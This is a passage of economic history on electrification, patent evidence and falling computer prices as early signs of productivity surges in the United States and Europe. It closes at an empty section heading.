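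Engineers also disagreed about which system was better. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing a factory's operating conditions, although he thought most new installations used unit drive. Utilities did some of the co-invention themselves. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

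### The signs before 1920

An observer with access to tariffs, trade journals and census returns could have followed several changes before 1920.

**The price of electricity** fell, though slowly at first. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell gave the usual charge for running a motor as $6 per horsepower a month, which Devine converts to about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*, calculate that American manufacturers paid an average of 1.27 cents in 1929. The two figures cover different kinds of customer, but they suggest that the price roughly halved in 38 years. It fell further in real terms because other prices rose. David and Wright date the substantial real fall to the years after 1914–17. Inflation was high from 1915 to 1920, so power became cheaper relative to other goods even where a utility held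 its price steady, and anyone who followed only the tariff in cents would have missed much of the change.

**Generating capacity** shifted from factories to utilities. Manufacturers at first built their own power stations, and in 1909 these supplied 64 per cent of factory motor capacity. Utilities then installed steam turbines, which cost less per unit of power the larger they were, and merged small local systems to get enough customers for the larger turbines. State regulation freed many utilities from town governments and helped them raise capital. By about 1914 they had more generating capacity than factories, railways, mines and other industrial users combined. The shift mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a power plant and had rented shaft power along with their floor space.

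Alternating current became the common standard for electricity supply. Nikola Tesla developed an alternating-current motor in 1888, Westinghouse put it on sale in 1892, and the Niagara Falls station began generating alternating current in 1895. Alternating current could travel long distances cheaply, and its motors were smaller, simpler and cheaper than direct-current ones. These motors ran at nearly constant speed, which was a serious fault until manufacturers began buying more specialised machines that needed less variation in speed.

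**The number of motors** rose quickly. Comprehensive sales figures for small motors are lacking, but dividing the capacity of factory motors by their average size, both reported in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives an estimate of about 375,000 motors in 1909, 740,000 in 1914, 1.4 million in 1919 and 3.5 million in 1929. The count nearly doubled every five years in the decade before the surge. It does not separate motors that drove single machines from those that drove groups, and nobody collected comprehensive data on which system factories used. The average size of motors running on purchased power gave no early warning, since it rose from 8.6 horsepower in 1909 to 9.3 in 1919 before falling to 8.2 by 1929.

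Wages rose sharply as immigration fell. More than a million immigrants a year, mostly European, had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war cut off this supply of labour and legislation in the early 1920s kept it low. David and Wright find that after 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to the general price level, than a decade earlier. Electricity was becoming cheaper in real terms, so labour became even more expensive relative to power.

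### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows electricity's share of factory power alongside output per hour worked and output per unit of capital. The shares come from Devine's horsepower figures, and he takes the productivity indexes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of capacity driving machines | Share of motor capacity on purchased power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
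|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | – | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 47 per cent in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved over forty years, then rose by half in one decade. Electricity's share of factory power capacity grew fastest between 1909 and 1919, when productivity growth did not accelerate. That share also overstates how much work electricity did in the 1920s, because unit drive needs more motor capacity for the same output.

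1919 is an awkward starting point because the economy was coming out of a war, so David and Wright also fitted trends to annual figures. They found that output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1 per cent a year in 1919–29. Growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity, the output that a given combination of labour and capital produces, rose from less than 1 per cent a year over three decades to more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. It accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

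This breadth suggests a common cause, and electricity is a good candidate. Industries that electrified more also raised their output per unit of capital more, and the link strengthened during the 1920s. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. Instead, both tended to rise together, which fits reorganised factories better than simple mechanisation.

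### The same motor at home

Household appliances were a second wave of complementary innovations. Vacuum cleaners, washing machines and refrigerators needed only fractional-horsepower motors, which had been of limited use in factories. Jovanovic and Rousseau write that electricity spread more widely among households after 1915, when central power grids expanded, and cite the cost of wiring as one reason for the delay.

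Households depended on the utilities more than factories did, because few could run their own generator. The most useful early sign for appliances was therefore the growth of the utilities' generating capacity, which more than tripled between 1907 and 1917 and more than tripled again by 1929. Utilities also had a reason to promote appliances, because lighting used their generators mainly in the evening. The Edison company had encouraged motors since the 1880s to fill the daytime hours. National output includes the manufacture of washing machines but not the unpaid hours they save, so most of the benefit of appliances would not have appeared in the productivity figures.

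### How much of the surge was due to electricity

Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that electrification generally produces a productivity surge like the American one. They compiled electricity use per factory worker for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For most of the period an American worker used about three times as much as a European one. Electricity use followed a similar path in the three European countries, but their productivity diverged. British growth picked up across the 1920s and 1930s, while French growth rose in the 1920s and then stalled. Judged by productivity alone, Germany comes close to a false alarm. Its output per worker grew by 2.1 per cent a year in 1886–1913 and 2.8 per cent in 1925–38, but growth varied so much that the difference is not statistically significant.

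They also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so one statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The test is demanding because it covers five years of slump and recovery. It also measures electricity use rather than reorganisation, and a factory that has rearranged its machines may use no more power than one that has only replaced its engine. But an observer who relied on electricity use as a sign would have had the same problem.

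Other historians credit a wider set of causes. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, attributes 83 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity in the private non-farm economy to manufacturing in 1919–29, but only 48 per cent during the Depression. Productivity across the economy nevertheless grew faster in 1929–41 than in any comparable period of the century, because transport, public utilities and distribution also advanced. Field accepts that electricity raised manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, but objects to treating it as the main source of growth throughout the interwar period and to the subjective criteria economists use to identify general-purpose technologies. Unlike David and Wright, the historian Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), suggests that the broad gains of the 1920s may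 owe more to America's tolerance for "creative destruction", the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones. Gains across many industries fit either explanation, so the link between electrification and capital productivity is stronger evidence for electricity's role.

*Powering Up productivity*, a study of American counties and industries between 1890 and 1940, challenges the view that productivity gains from electrification were delayed. It compares industries that had used more or less energy before electrification, in places nearer to or farther from early hydroelectric plants. It finds that electricity brought rapid and lasting gains in output per worker, and that new investment and organisational changes followed quickly. If that is right, much of the national delay came from electricity's slow spread to more factories, and the places near early dams would have shown the gains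 first.

David and Wright's earlier paper answers part of Ristuccia and Solomou's objection. It describes electrification and the change in the labour market as largely separate developments that met in the 1920s. High wages gave firms a reason to reorganise, and the decade's strong investment in new plant gave them the opportunity. American high schools were also turning out workers who could learn a succession of new routines. Britain had an overvalued currency, lost export markets and a weaker system of training, and it built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. Even so, output per unit of capital rose in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, as it did in most American ones.

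David and Wright put Britain's electrification level with that of the United States by the end of the 1930s, but Ristuccia and Solomou's per-worker figures put Britain far behind. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that British industry had adopted electricity widely but used it less intensively. David and Wright's explanation of the surge fits the American evidence best, but it is hard to test elsewhere because any country without a surge can be said to have lacked some complement.

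### Lead times

Taking 1919 as the start of the surge gives these lead times:

| Sign | Date | Years before the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating-current motor on sale | 1892 | 27 |
| Separate motors on presses at the Government Printing Office | by 1899 | about 20 |
| Electricity reaches a quarter of factory power | 1909 | 10 |
| Number of factory motors roughly doubles in five years | 1914 | 5 |
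| Utilities' capacity passes that of all industrial users | about 1914 | 5 |
| Real electricity prices fall and real wages jump | 1914–20 | 0–5 |
| Average size of motors on purchased power falls | after 1919 | none |

Utilities grew before household appliances spread in the 1920s, with the same lead of about five years. The signs closest to the factory surge were the most informative about its timing, but an observer in 1914 could not have predicted one of them, the jump in wages, from the electricity figures. That jump depended on a war and on immigration laws that Congress had not yet passed.

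## Electrical inventions in other industries: what the patents showed

Electricity prices, generating capacity and motor counts show firms' use of electricity, while patents can show whether people in other industries were inventing with it. American electrical patents are the best-studied test of whether such inventing gives early warning of a wave of complementary innovations. The first economists to run this test concluded that electricity was not a general-purpose technology.

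### Citations from fifty years later

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas published the test in 2004 as *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* They sorted the patents of publicly traded companies in the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and compared the four groups by citations. Kander, Enflo and Schön dispute the conclusion in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007), but they also summarise the measures. A patent counted as original if it cited few earlier ones. It counted as general if many later patents from many fields cited it, which is the property the generality index measures. The average time between a patent's grant and its later citations measured how long its influence lasted.

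Electrical patents were broader in scope and more original than the others, by measures available when they were granted. But they later received fewer citations, from a narrower range of industries, and had a shorter period of influence. Only two of the ten most general patents were electrical, though two more used electricity as a source of power. Moser and Nicholas concluded that other fields, such as chemicals, fit the definition of a general-purpose technology at least as well. They suggested that the productivity gains of the 1920s came from late nineteenth-century scientific advances in general.

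All the later citations came from patents granted between 1976 and 2002, because the digital record of American patents began in the mid-1970s. A patent from 1925 was therefore scored on citations made 51 to 77 years later. A motor control that every machine-builder copied in 1930 but nobody needed by 1976 would have scored zero. Low scores are weak evidence about the 1920s, and nobody at the time could have calculated them.

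A much larger study, *Invention Machines* (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, 2016), also found nothing unusual about electricity in this period. It used a database of 90 million patents from around the world to estimate how many citations patents in each field and year received, other things being equal. Electrical engineering patents received an average number of citations until the 1970s, when computing raised the number. Instrument patents received more than the average from 1920 onwards, almost entirely because of control technology, the devices that regulate machinery electrically or mechanically.

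That result weakens the case for electricity less than it seems to. Electrical controls were one way electricity entered other industries, so part of electricity's influence probably appears under instruments in the database. Koutroumpis and colleagues also adjust for the number of patents and citations in each field, which may reduce the advantage of a fast-growing field.

### A tape recorder that cited no electrical patents

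Tracing patent citations can miss inventions that merely use electricity. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017; GPT stands for general-purpose technology) gives the example of a magnetic tape recorder for television pictures, which the American company Ampex patented in 1960. The machine could not work without electricity, and its patent discusses electromagnetic recording and the electrical characteristics of the recording heads. But the patent is classified mainly under computers and communications, and it cites only patents in that category and in mechanical engineering, so a researcher tracing citations would find no link to electrical invention.

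Kander and colleagues' general explanation is that inventors cite the specific advances they build on and have no need to cite common knowledge. Makers of modern lamps and designers of microchips do not cite electrical patents from the 1880s. Inventors therefore cite a technology's basic patents less as it spreads.

This objection removes the evidence against electricity but adds none in its favour. Basic chemistry also became common knowledge, so chemical patents should have lost citations in the same way. If minor and universal technologies can both score low, a low score cannot distinguish between them, and the comparison needs another measure.

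### Words and shared classes

Petralia used the number of patents, the words in them and how examiners classified them instead of citations. He worked from the full archive of American patents since 1836. The table gives the share of all patents in three of his categories.

| Year | Electrical | Chemical | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 1.1% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| 1870 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 33.6% |
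| 1880 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 34.5% |
| 1890 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 38.5% |
| 1900 | 5.3% | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| 1920 | 7.8% | 8.0% | 40.3% |
| 1930 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 36.1% |

Over the eighty years, the number of electrical patents grew about 2.7 per cent a year faster than patents as a whole, partly because a category that starts near zero can multiply easily. The electrical share quadrupled between 1870 and 1890 and then fell, so an observer in 1900 might have thought the burst of electrical invention was over, although factories had barely begun to electrify. During the 1920s the chemical share grew faster than the electrical share, which gives some support to Moser and Nicholas's doubts.

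For his second measure, Petralia searched the text of every patent for a long list of words such as "electric", "electrode" and "electromagnet", and counted a patent outside the electrical category as a user of electricity if it contained one of them. In 1850 fewer than 5 per cent of non-electrical classes contained such a patent. By the end of the 1930s more than 80 per cent did. The Ampex recorder is readily found with this method.

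The method also has weaknesses. A class counts the same whether one of its patents mentions electricity or a hundred do, so the measure shows how widely electrical inventions spread across classes but not how common they were within each one. Growth in the number of patents also raised the chance that at least one in each class would use an electrical word. Some words on the list, such as "electrician" and "electropuncture", are poor evidence that an invention depended on electric power. Even so, the rise from almost no classes to nearly all of them is too large to dismiss as an accident of the word list.

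The third measure tracks inventions that combine fields. Patent examiners often place one patent in several classes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) reports that 77 per cent of American patents granted between 1790 and 2010 carry at least two technology codes, which are finer divisions than classes. Examiners put the Ampex recorder in a class for magnetic storage and in an electrical class for processing video signals. Petralia counted how many classes outside its own category each technology shared patents with. Electricity shared patents with few outside classes at first, but by the early 1920s it shared them with more than any other category did.

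A category's size affects this count. Electricity had only 54 classes, so it could combine with roughly 380 others, while mechanical technology had about 120 and could combine with only about 310. But there were four or five times as many mechanical patents as electrical ones, and each could form a new combination. Neither effect explains why electricity moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, since the number of classes was the same throughout.

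### Who made the crossover inventions

In *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Lo and Sutthiphisal (2008) looked for crossover inventions by searching a database for patents granted in 1890 and 1910 that contained the word "electric". They found 3,414 and read each one, because the Patent Office classified patents by function rather than by underlying technology. They excluded electric lighting and transport, as well as advances in the electrical industry itself, such as batteries and dynamos. That left 457 crossover patents in 1890 and 856 in 1910, including an electric razor, a safety device for slaughtering animals and a mechanism that stopped textile warping machines. About half of the crossover patents were meant for households and half for industry.

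Inventors had sold the rights to 35 per cent of the 1890 group and 45 per cent of the 1910 group by the time the patents were granted, compared with about 30 per cent of patents in general in both years. Most patents in any period protect ideas of little value, so these higher rates are useful evidence that buyers took the crossover inventions seriously.

Lo and Sutthiphisal found little sign that electrical inventions in other industries, or crossover inventions, clustered around the electrical industry, where inventors could learn from specialists. In 1890 Massachusetts produced more than 20 per cent of patents in the electrical industry but less than 10 per cent of crossover patents. The counties containing Lynn, Pittsburgh and Schenectady, the homes of Thomson-Houston, Westinghouse and General Electric, had a share of crossover patents less than a quarter as large as their share of core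 electrical patents.

Comparing states of similar population and density, they found that 10 per cent more patents of all kinds went with about 10 per cent more crossover patents, while 10 per cent more core electrical patents went with only about 1 per cent more. When they added the number of people in scientific occupations, such as chemists and engineers, to the comparison, 10 per cent more of these workers went with about 7 per cent more crossover patents. Heavier use of electricity in a state's factories had a small effect, and the number of telegraph operators had almost none.

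Lo and Sutthiphisal used census records, city directories and obituaries to trace the careers of inventors who patented electrical inventions in other industries, and collected more than 19,000 of their lifetime patents. Only about a tenth of these inventors had first patented in the electrical industry. Among inventors whose education is known, 28 per cent of the 1890 group and 50 per cent of the 1910 group had attended college, compared with less than 10 per cent of inventors in shoes and textiles. Part of that gap may reflect better records for the crossover inventors. Before their first patent, 41 per cent had trained or worked in a technical field other than electricity. Byron Brooks, who added electrical improvements to typewriters late in his career, had been a professor of mathematics.

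At any given age, an inventor trained as an electrician or electrical engineer was about 1.6 times as likely as one without technical training to file a first crossover patent. Living near the electrical industry mattered little. These are correlations, and scientists may have moved to states that were already inventive. Still, the census count of engineers and chemists was a better predictor of where electrical inventions would appear next than the location of General Electric.

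Thomson's *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?* gives the telegraph a much larger role. He studied 5,300 patents that 250 telegraph inventors received between 1836 and 1929, and argues that the industry's people and practical knowledge were essential to later electrical invention. The two findings are compatible if the telegraph supplied the people who developed electrical technology, while the inventors who later applied it to typewriters and textile machines came from elsewhere. Thomson identifies science spread through colleges and publications as the other main source of knowledge, which fits the evidence on crossover inventors.

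### Whether the patents went with growth

Kander and colleagues point out that Moser and Nicholas drew conclusions about productivity without measuring it. Petralia looked for an economic effect in American counties. Between 1860 and 1930, manufacturing output per head grew about 11 per cent more between censuses in counties where someone had recently patented an electrical invention than in other counties, after he allowed for fixed differences between places. The effect became statistically significant only after the 1910s, which matches the national surge. The published version, *GPTs and growth* (Petralia 2021), concentrates on 1920 to 1930 and again finds faster growth and higher wages in such counties.

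These results are limited as evidence about early signs because the patents and the growth overlap in time. In the 2017 version, the patents come from the five years before each census, and growth is measured up to that census. Petralia tried to separate cause from effect by using electrical patents from before 1876, when there was no electricity supply to attract inventors, to predict which counties would be patenting in 1900–1930. This method gives an effect about seven times as large, equivalent to output per head more than doubling relative to other counties. That is hard to believe. Places with electrical inventors in the 1860s probably had other lasting advantages that his controls did not capture.

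Kander and colleagues tested electricity's effect on Swedish industry using energy productivity, the value of output per unit of energy. Switching to electricity can raise this figure simply because the fuel burned at the power station isn't counted. In an invented example, a workshop burns 100 megawatt-hours of coal to make goods worth 1,000 kronor, or 10 kronor per megawatt-hour. If it then makes the same goods with motors that use 40 megawatt-hours of electricity, the figure rises to 25. But if a power station burns 120 megawatt-hours of fuel to supply that electricity, the true figure falls to 8.3. The researchers therefore recalculated energy productivity as if each industry had generated its own electricity from fuel, at the efficiency of the time.

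They then tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two series that drift over time. In machinery and chemicals, where electricity had many uses, electricity use was cointegrated with energy productivity, and the link survived the correction. Energy productivity adjusted to electricity use, not the reverse. They found no link on the railways or in metals, where electricity mainly replaced other sources of power or heat. Fuel use was not cointegrated with energy productivity in any of the four industries.

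The contrast supports the view that electricity raised productivity where firms could reorganise around it, and it fits the uneven gains that Ristuccia and Solomou found. But the machinery and chemicals data start in 1936, so they cannot show whether anything changed before the American surge. Four industries in one country are also a small sample.

### What an observer could have counted

The table compares each measure with 1919, the start of the productivity surge.

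| Measure | When it moved | Years before 1919 | Possible to compute then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later citations | 1976–2002 | none | no |
| Electrical share of patents | quadrupled 1870–1890 | about 30 | yes, by hand |
| Crossover patents | nearly doubled 1890–1910 | about 10 | yes, with much reading |
| Electrical words in other classes | rose between 1850 and the late 1930s | no single date | hardly |
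| Shared classes | electricity first by the early 1920s | about none | not with the same classes |

The electrical share of patents gave the earliest warning but the least precise, because it counted improvements in dynamos together with uses of electricity in other industries. In 1890 it would have shown an observer that electrical invention was growing quickly, which was already clear from the new power stations and street lamps.

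Text searches need machine-readable documents. The US Patent and Trademark Office began putting its archive into bulk digital form only in 2006, and researchers are still converting other countries' records. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) uses AI models to extract data from scanned German patents of 1877–1918. The problem with shared classes is that the Patent Office reclassifies old patents whenever it creates a new class, so Petralia's categories reflect knowledge that examiners in 1910 did not have. Someone using the classes in use at the time might have found a different ranking.

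The count of crossover patents was the most useful of these measures, and people at the time could have compiled it because patents were public. Lo and Sutthiphisal's list comes to about 1,700 a year, or seven each working day. Without a searchable database, several clerks would have had to look through every patent granted that year to find them. By 1911, eight years before factory productivity took off, they could have reported that electrical inventions for other industries had almost doubled in twenty years. But because only two years have been counted, we don't know whether the rise was steady or sudden, or whether it sped up before the productivity surge.

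It is also unclear how often a rise like this would have been a false alarm. Around 1900, compressed air and gas engines also seemed like promising ways to drive machines, and counting the patents that used them would show whether electricity's spread was unusual. Petralia extended his measures to computing in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (2020), but computing succeeded too, so a comparison with technologies that disappointed is still missing.

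## Microprocessors and the falling price of computing, 1971–2000

The price of computing halved about every three years for four decades, whereas the price of electricity took the 38 years before 1929 to roughly halve. If any price can give early warning of a wave of complementary innovations, the price of computing should. Yet American productivity growth did not revive until about 1995, 24 years after Intel put the first microprocessor on general sale.

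### A computer as a component

Researchers at Bell Labs built the first transistor, an electrical switch, in 1947. In 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor each found a way to put a circuit of transistors on one chip. The earliest chips stored data. A microprocessor is a chip that carries out instructions, and its buyer can change what it does by writing different software. Intel developed its first microprocessor for Busicom, a Japanese calculator firm, kept the rights to the design and released the chip commercially in 1971 (Jorgenson, *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, 2001). That chip had 2,300 transistors, while Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million.

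The microprocessor turned computing into an intermediate good. A manufacturer who wanted a product to calculate or respond to its surroundings could now buy a standard chip and program it instead of designing a special circuit. Like the small electric motor, the same component served many industries.

Personal computers were the most visible result. IBM launched its version in 1981, using an Intel processor and an operating system licensed from Microsoft. Other manufacturers put microprocessors into controllers, the small computers that run a single machine, such as a car engine or machine tool. Makers of telephone switches and network terminals also came to rely on chips. Jorgenson credits chips with lowering the cost of aircraft, cars and scientific instruments.

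Most chip sales do not appear directly in gross domestic product, which counts final products. When an American chipmaker sells to an American computer maker, the sale and the purchase cancel out, leaving only net exports of chips. Anyone studying the effect of cheaper chips therefore has to look at the prices of the products that contain them.

### Pricing a machine that keeps improving

Suppose a computer costs $2,000 and performs 10 million operations a second. A year later, the manufacturer charges the same price for a machine that performs 20 million. The quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed amount of performance, has halved from $200 to $100 for each million operations a second.

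Buyers also care about things other than speed, so statisticians need a way to value the improvement. The matched-model method compares the price of an identical product at two dates, which works only while the product stays on sale. The hedonic method uses the prices of many machines on sale at the same time to estimate how much more buyers pay for extra speed or memory. If they pay 60 per cent more for a machine that is twice as fast, the second-year computer is worth 1.6 times as much as the first-year one. Its quality-adjusted price is $2,000 ÷ 1.6 = $1,250, a fall of 37.5 per cent.

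Gregory Chow pioneered the hedonic method for computers at IBM, in research published in 1967. He found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by more than 20 per cent a year between 1960 and 1965. The US national accounts did not adopt quality-adjusted computer prices until 1985, and Edward Denison, who had run the accounts a few years earlier, attacked the change. Specialists therefore had evidence of the fall in computer prices almost two decades before it entered the official figures.

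### Four decades of falling prices

Jovanovic and Rousseau find that computer prices fell by a factor of about 10,000 relative to consumer prices between 1960 and 2000. To cover that period, they joined an index of mainframes, minicomputers and personal computers for 1960–78 to one of personal computers alone for 1979–99, and they acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. Jorgenson's figures show a similar decline. His computer price index fell from 662.98 in 1960 to 0.39 in 1999, a factor of 1,700, while prices in general rose nearly fivefold, so computers became about 8,000 times cheaper relative to everything else.

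Dividing Jorgenson's computer index by his price index for total output gives the average fall in each period:

| Period | Fall in the relative price of computers (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1960–71 | 22.6 |
| 1971–81 | 22.5 |
| 1981–95 | 15.0 |
| 1995–99 | 28.7 |

In this series, computer prices fell at the same rate in the decade before the microprocessor arrived in 1971 as in the decade after. The decline slowed after 1981, as personal computers spread. Observers in 1965 and 1980 would have seen nearly the same trend, although the productivity revival was 30 years away in 1965 and 15 years away in 1980.

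If the price of computing falls steadily, someone who knows the price at which a particular use becomes profitable can estimate when that will happen. Suppose a washing machine maker would pay up to $20 for a controller chip that costs $200 in 1974. If the price halves every three years, it will reach $20 in about ten years, and the company can plan for 1984. Shipowners could do a similar calculation with coal in 1865. Nobody could do it for the whole economy, because each use has its own threshold price and many depend on other inputs.

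Software, the most important of those inputs, did not get much cheaper. In Jorgenson's figures, its price relative to other goods was flat for much of the period and began to fall only in the late 1980s. The official index probably understates the fall because statisticians priced the software that firms wrote for themselves by programmers' wages, thereby assuming that programmers never became more productive.

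### The faster fall of 1994–95

A change in the trend is a more promising sign than a steady trend, which does not point to a particular date. Chip prices began falling much faster in 1994, and computer prices followed in 1995. Jorgenson linked the change to a shorter product cycle. In the mid-1990s, stronger competition led chipmakers to introduce a new generation of chips every two years instead of about every three.

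If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, shortening the cycle from three years to two increases the annual fall in cost from 21 to 29 per cent. The fall in microprocessor prices sped up by far more, to over half each year. Part of the difference came from narrower profit margins, as Intel faced tougher competition from AMD. After 2001 chip prices fell more slowly, although the industry kept to the two-year cycle. A change in the price trend can therefore reflect competition among sellers as well as progress in the technology.

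The later slowdown may also be partly due to measurement error. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) present evidence that chip technology kept advancing rapidly and that the official microprocessor price index substantially understated later price declines.

The productivity revival began almost at once. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel date it to 1995–2004. Jorgenson reports that output growth rose from 2.4 per cent a year in 1990–95 to 4.1 per cent in 1995–99. Firms bought equipment faster as it became cheaper, and growth in the services of computers, software and communications equipment rose from 12 to 19 per cent a year. Additional capital of all kinds raised annual output growth by nearly one percentage point, and information technology accounted for more than half of that.

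About half of the rise in productivity growth took place in the industries that make information technology. Economists infer much of the productivity growth in those industries from the falling prices of their products, so this half largely reflects the same fall in prices. The other half, in the rest of the economy, is better evidence of complementary innovation because it depended on what firms did with their computers, including how they reorganised their work.

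The price fall may also have been a result of wider use. *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2001) models computer makers as learning from experience. In its data, each doubling of cumulative computer sales, adjusted for quality, went with a price about 35 per cent lower. The paper dates the faster fall to after 1990 and attributes most of it to faster growth in sales. If this is right, the faster fall was partly a symptom of adoption that was already accelerating. The evidence for computers is weak, however. With the long-run trend removed, the correlation between predicted and actual prices was only 0.08, compared with 0.74 for electricity and 0.86 for motor vehicles.

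The change was also hard to see at the time because the US Producer Price Index did not hold chip quality constant until 1997. The index therefore missed the 1994 acceleration in price declines, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not revise the earlier figures. The national accounts began using better chip prices in 1996. Chip buyers could see what they were paying, but an economist relying on official prices would have found the sign only after the revival had started.

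### Did investors see it coming in 1973?

American share prices collapsed in 1973–74, which some economists regard as a very early sign of the computer's effects. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the market value of listed companies fell from 113 per cent of GDP in 1968 to 45 per cent in 1974 and stayed there for ten years.

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors recognised that computing would make established firms' equipment and methods obsolete, and that newer firms would exploit the technology. The newer firms were not yet publicly traded, so share prices reflected only the expected harm to established firms.

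A hypothetical example shows why share prices could fall long before profits did. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $200 to an investor who requires a 5 per cent return. If investors learn that the payments will stop after 15 years, its price drops immediately by 48 per cent, to $104, even though the firm's earnings have not changed.

Jovanovic lists several facts that fit this account. Intel had developed its second processor by late 1972, so investors could have known how quickly computing might improve. Shares in industries that used computers heavily fell the most. Households also saved less, as they would if they expected to be richer later. When the market recovered, firms listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of its rise in value between 1981 and 1996.

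The obvious alternative explanation is oil. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, note that the largest stock market falls came in the last quarter of 1973 and during 1974, immediately after the oil-exporting countries announced their embargo in October 1973. They estimate that real energy prices rose 34 per cent over 1973–74, while Wei's *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* gives 80 per cent.

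Jovanovic objects that energy was too small a share of costs to halve the value of companies, and that an oil shock should have reduced current earnings more than future ones, raising share prices relative to earnings. Instead, the price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large companies, fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years. In Wei's model, energy accounts for only about 2 per cent of the fall. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva concede that industries with high energy costs did not lose the most value.

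One explanation is that expensive energy reduced companies' market value by making fuel-hungry equipment obsolete. If so, the industries whose energy costs later fell most as a share of output should have lost the most value in 1973–74. The data support this, but the correlation is only 0.28. The 2007 version of the model explains nearly half of the fall in the ratio of companies' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. The 2010 version explains a third, or more than half if it includes government subsidies for new equipment.

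Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, tested the computing explanation for the fall in share values. In his model, old equipment loses value only when firms have more of it than they want and cannot turn it into anything else. News of a better technology to come would have this effect only if firms stopped buying the old kind of equipment altogether, and in his calibration the news alone did not lower share values. The immediate arrival of the new technology could have produced the full fall, but investment would then have doubled and the economy would have boomed, whereas the American economy stagnated.

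When he added the actual slowdown in the productivity of older methods of production, the model matched the economy and yielded a 20 per cent fall, less than half of the real one. He deliberately chose several assumptions that favoured the computing explanation, which strengthens this result. He also found that every broad industry lost at least 30 per cent of its market value between 1972 and 1974, which suggests an economy-wide cause.

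Computing probably contributed to the fall but did not cause most of it. The rival explanations overlap because some of the energy-saving equipment that Alpanda and Peralta-Alva describe was computerised. An investor in 1974 could not have separated these explanations. Electrification does not support treating such a collapse as a regular sign, since Jovanovic and Rousseau found no similar fall in the early 1890s.

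### From the first chip to the revival

Taking 1995 as the start of the wave gives these lead times:

| Sign | Date | Years before 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Chow publishes quality-adjusted computer prices | 1967 | 28 |
| Intel sells the first microprocessor | 1971 | 24 |
| Stock market falls | 1973–74 | about 21 |
| IBM launches its personal computer | 1981 | 14 |
| National accounts adopt quality-adjusted computer prices | 1985 | 10 |
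| Chip prices start falling faster | 1994 | about 1 |
| Computer prices start falling faster | 1995 | none |

Industries adopted computing at different times, so a single starting date is misleading. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures for 62 industries, computers and software already made up more than 5 per cent of the capital stock in six by 1975. Some others did not adopt the technology substantially until after 1985, several years after the personal computer appeared.

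## Business software and the reorganisation of firms, 1960–2000

Firms needed much more than cheap hardware to use computers well. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, report that hardware purchases historically took between a fifth and a quarter of a typical corporate data centre's budget. Halving the price of hardware would therefore lower the total by at most 12.5 per cent. The rest of the budget went on running the systems, and firms also had to train the specialists who maintained them and the departments that used them.

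According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the sector that includes computer makers produced a third of the growth in American total factor productivity in the 1980s, though it made up less than 3 per cent of the private economy. Computer manufacturing had become far more efficient, but using computers had not yet raised productivity comparably in other sectors.

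### Inventing a purpose for the system

A company-wide computer system of the 1980s kept accounts, ran payroll or handled reservations, often for hundreds of users at once. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that installing the machine was easier than working out what to use its output for and then changing jobs, reporting lines and procedures to suit. Banks, for example, began by automating their records. They needed long experience before they co-invented cash machines, sorted statements and call centres that could settle a customer's problem.

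Co-invention by the firms that used computers moved more slowly than invention in the computer industry. Chip and software designers draw on an organised body of science and can sell one successful design tens of millions of times. Managers know much less about how organisations work. Each firm also has to fit a system to its own routines, so a solution that works in one firm may be of little use in the next.

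### Who left the mainframe first

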